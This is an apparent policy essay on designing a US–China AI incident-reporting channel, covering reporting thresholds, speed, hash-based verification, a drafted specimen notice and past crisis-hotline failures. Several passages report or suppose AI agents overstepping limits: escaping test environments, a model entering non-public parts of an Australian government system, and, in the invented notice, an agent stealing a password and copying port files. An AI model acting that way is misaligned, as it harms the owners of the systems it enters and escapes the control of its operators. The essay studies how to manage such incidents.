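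Sceptics of such dialogues say that the participants have no influence, or that the Chinese ones merely repeat official lines. The second complaint partly weakens the first, because a scholar who can repeat the official line accurately and explain the reasons for it is probably in touch with the officials who set it. However, the Americans lose independent opinion. Tsinghua CISS lists 17 team members, including an institute director from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, and mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". The unnamed members may have the best access, but outsiders cannot check.

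The Chinese members' published work is also evidence against the claim that they merely repeat official positions. Sun Chenghao's hopeful reading of the American record and Qi Haotian's more pessimistic view of the rivalry imply different advice to Beijing.

The incident channel is a better test of the dialogue's influence than Lima was. If the two governments adopt definitions that had previously appeared only in the glossaries, the experts will have a good claim to some of the credit.

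### What the incident channel has to settle

Exchanging phone numbers is easier than agreeing on how to use them. In a commentary reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, says the two sides must settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one of them fails to report. It cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the specifics would wait for November. The account also gives a reason for reporting that American officials seldom mention, which is that without notices there is no record of past cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

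The governments would first need to decide which incidents to report. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI agents escape from American companies' test environments 300 times a year and reach a network in China in four of those cases. If the two governments agreed to report every "loss of control", Washington would have to send Beijing 300 notices a year, and Beijing might overlook the four important ones. If they instead agreed to report any case in which the other government could mistake an AI system's actions for an attack, Washington would send about four. That rule fits Bessent's aim of preventing misunderstanding and avoids the term "loss of control", which the American and Chinese experts define differently. It would miss some dangers, such as terrorists stealing a model, so the governments would need to list those separately.

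The AI incident channel would need staff on duty at all hours, because Bessent and He can't always be available and 2 p.m. in Washington in winter is 3 a.m. in Beijing. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed this problem in 1987 by agreeing to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where staff work around the clock and exchange notices in fixed formats. An AI desk would also need people who read both languages and an engineer who can tell a malfunction from a break-in. Its staff should be able to send a first notice without waiting for a minister.

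The two governments also have to learn of an incident in time. The company running the agent will usually know first, and it may delay reporting for fear of lawsuits or embarrassment. Unless each government requires its companies to report incidents to it quickly, the information it sends through the channel will be out of date.

Speed matters because software acts faster than officials do. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 360 in an hour, so it is better to send a short notice, marked as incomplete, within an hour or so of discovery and a fuller one later. The first notice should be written, like messages on the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963, because speech is easier to misunderstand and harder to check. It should be in both languages, with all times in one time zone. It should use network addresses and file names as much as possible, since they need no translation.

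The receiver will first want to check that the notice is real. A criminal or a third government might forge one, so the two desks need to exchange codes in advance. The receiver can then compare the notice's claims with its own records. If a US notice lists two network addresses and Chinese engineers find traffic from exactly those two, the United States gains some credibility, but it loses much more if they find traffic from a third.

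A further check uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one letter in the file changes the hash. The sender can include the hash of the agent's activity log in the notice and hand over the log weeks later. The receiver then recomputes the hash, and if it matches, nobody has altered the log since the day of the notice. The sender could still have falsified the log before sending the notice.

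### A specimen notice

Accidents of this kind already happen. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Bessent has blamed OpenAI's management for another case, in which agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Australia is an American ally, but a similar notice to China might read as follows, with invented details.

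> AI INCIDENT, FIRST NOTICE, INCOMPLETE. From the United States to China, 3 March 2027, 14:20 UTC. An AI agent under test at an American company entered the scheduling system of a port operator in Ningbo without permission. No person or government agency instructed it to do so. The first known entry was at 11:05 UTC, and the company stopped the agent at 13:40 UTC. The agent used the addresses 203.0.113.17 and 203.0.113.18. It obtained a staff password and copied about 40 megabytes of files to a server in the United States. We have found no sign that it changed or deleted anything. We do not yet know whether it left a way back in. Please block both addresses, change the password and keep your records. The hash of the agent's log is attached. We will send a second notice by 20:20 UTC.

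Even if everything in this notice is true, a competent analyst in Beijing could still conclude that it describes an attack. The agent stole a password and copied files, as a spy would. A large port would matter to the Chinese navy in a war over Taiwan. The statement that nobody ordered the intrusion is weak evidence, because an intelligence agency that feared discovery would say the same. The American request to block two addresses might be meant to keep Chinese engineers from looking for others. The line about a possible way back in, which an honest official included to be candid, could be read as a threat.

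In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that one country may mistake a technical event for an attack, because the two have no shared criteria for when to notify each other of an incident and no common understanding of how to respond.

The notice becomes more believable if it reveals something a spy would want to keep secret, such as the exact flaw the agent used to get in. More reassuring adjectives would not have this effect. A company that entered by accident loses little by revealing the flaw, while an intelligence agency loses its access to the port and to any other system with the same flaw. But American spies may be using the flaw elsewhere, in which case the drafters of an honest notice will come under pressure to leave it out. If they do, readers will not be able to tell the notice from a dishonest one.

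China would have the same difficulty with notices it sent to the United States. In his interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that an American lead was the best defence against them, according to AsiaOne. An official who believes that would be slow to accept a Chinese notice about an accident.

### What a crisis line does not solve

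The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since a 1998 agreement and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but neither has been dependable during crises.

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. By American accounts, US diplomats in Beijing phoned Chinese ministries for about twelve hours before anyone senior would talk to them. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the American ambassador delivered a letter that used the words "very sorry". Beijing presented the letter at home as an apology, and Washington denied that it was one.

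In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, and China declined. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

The two silences probably had different causes. In 2001 China's leaders seem to have needed time to establish what had happened and decide on a position, and no official wanted to speak before they had. In 2023 the refusal was a protest. Some Chinese strategists object more generally that crisis lines work like seat belts for a reckless driver and would encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer to China. No equipment can fix these problems, and Washington can't tell whether a Chinese official is waiting for instructions or refusing to talk.

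The twelve-hour wait in 2001 was long, but the plane was already on the ground. The agent that acts every ten seconds would take 4,320 actions in that time, so an AI notice has to be useful even if nobody replies. The specimen lists the addresses to block and the password to change. The port's engineers could do both before anyone in Beijing had decided what the intrusion meant, provided the Chinese desk had authority to pass them the notice.

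Calls between the two militaries have sometimes gone better. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that the United States was not about to attack. Milley later told senators that intelligence had suggested the Chinese were worried about an attack. He and Li had known each other for about five years. Li took both calls, but whether he believed Milley is not public.

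That history supports the view in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article from the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Operators on the Washington–Moscow line send each other test messages every hour, whatever the state of relations. If the American and Chinese AI desks did the same, each would know within the hour if the other had stopped answering. If they also exchanged notices about minor incidents, each would have some idea of what a normal notice looks like before it received an alarming one.
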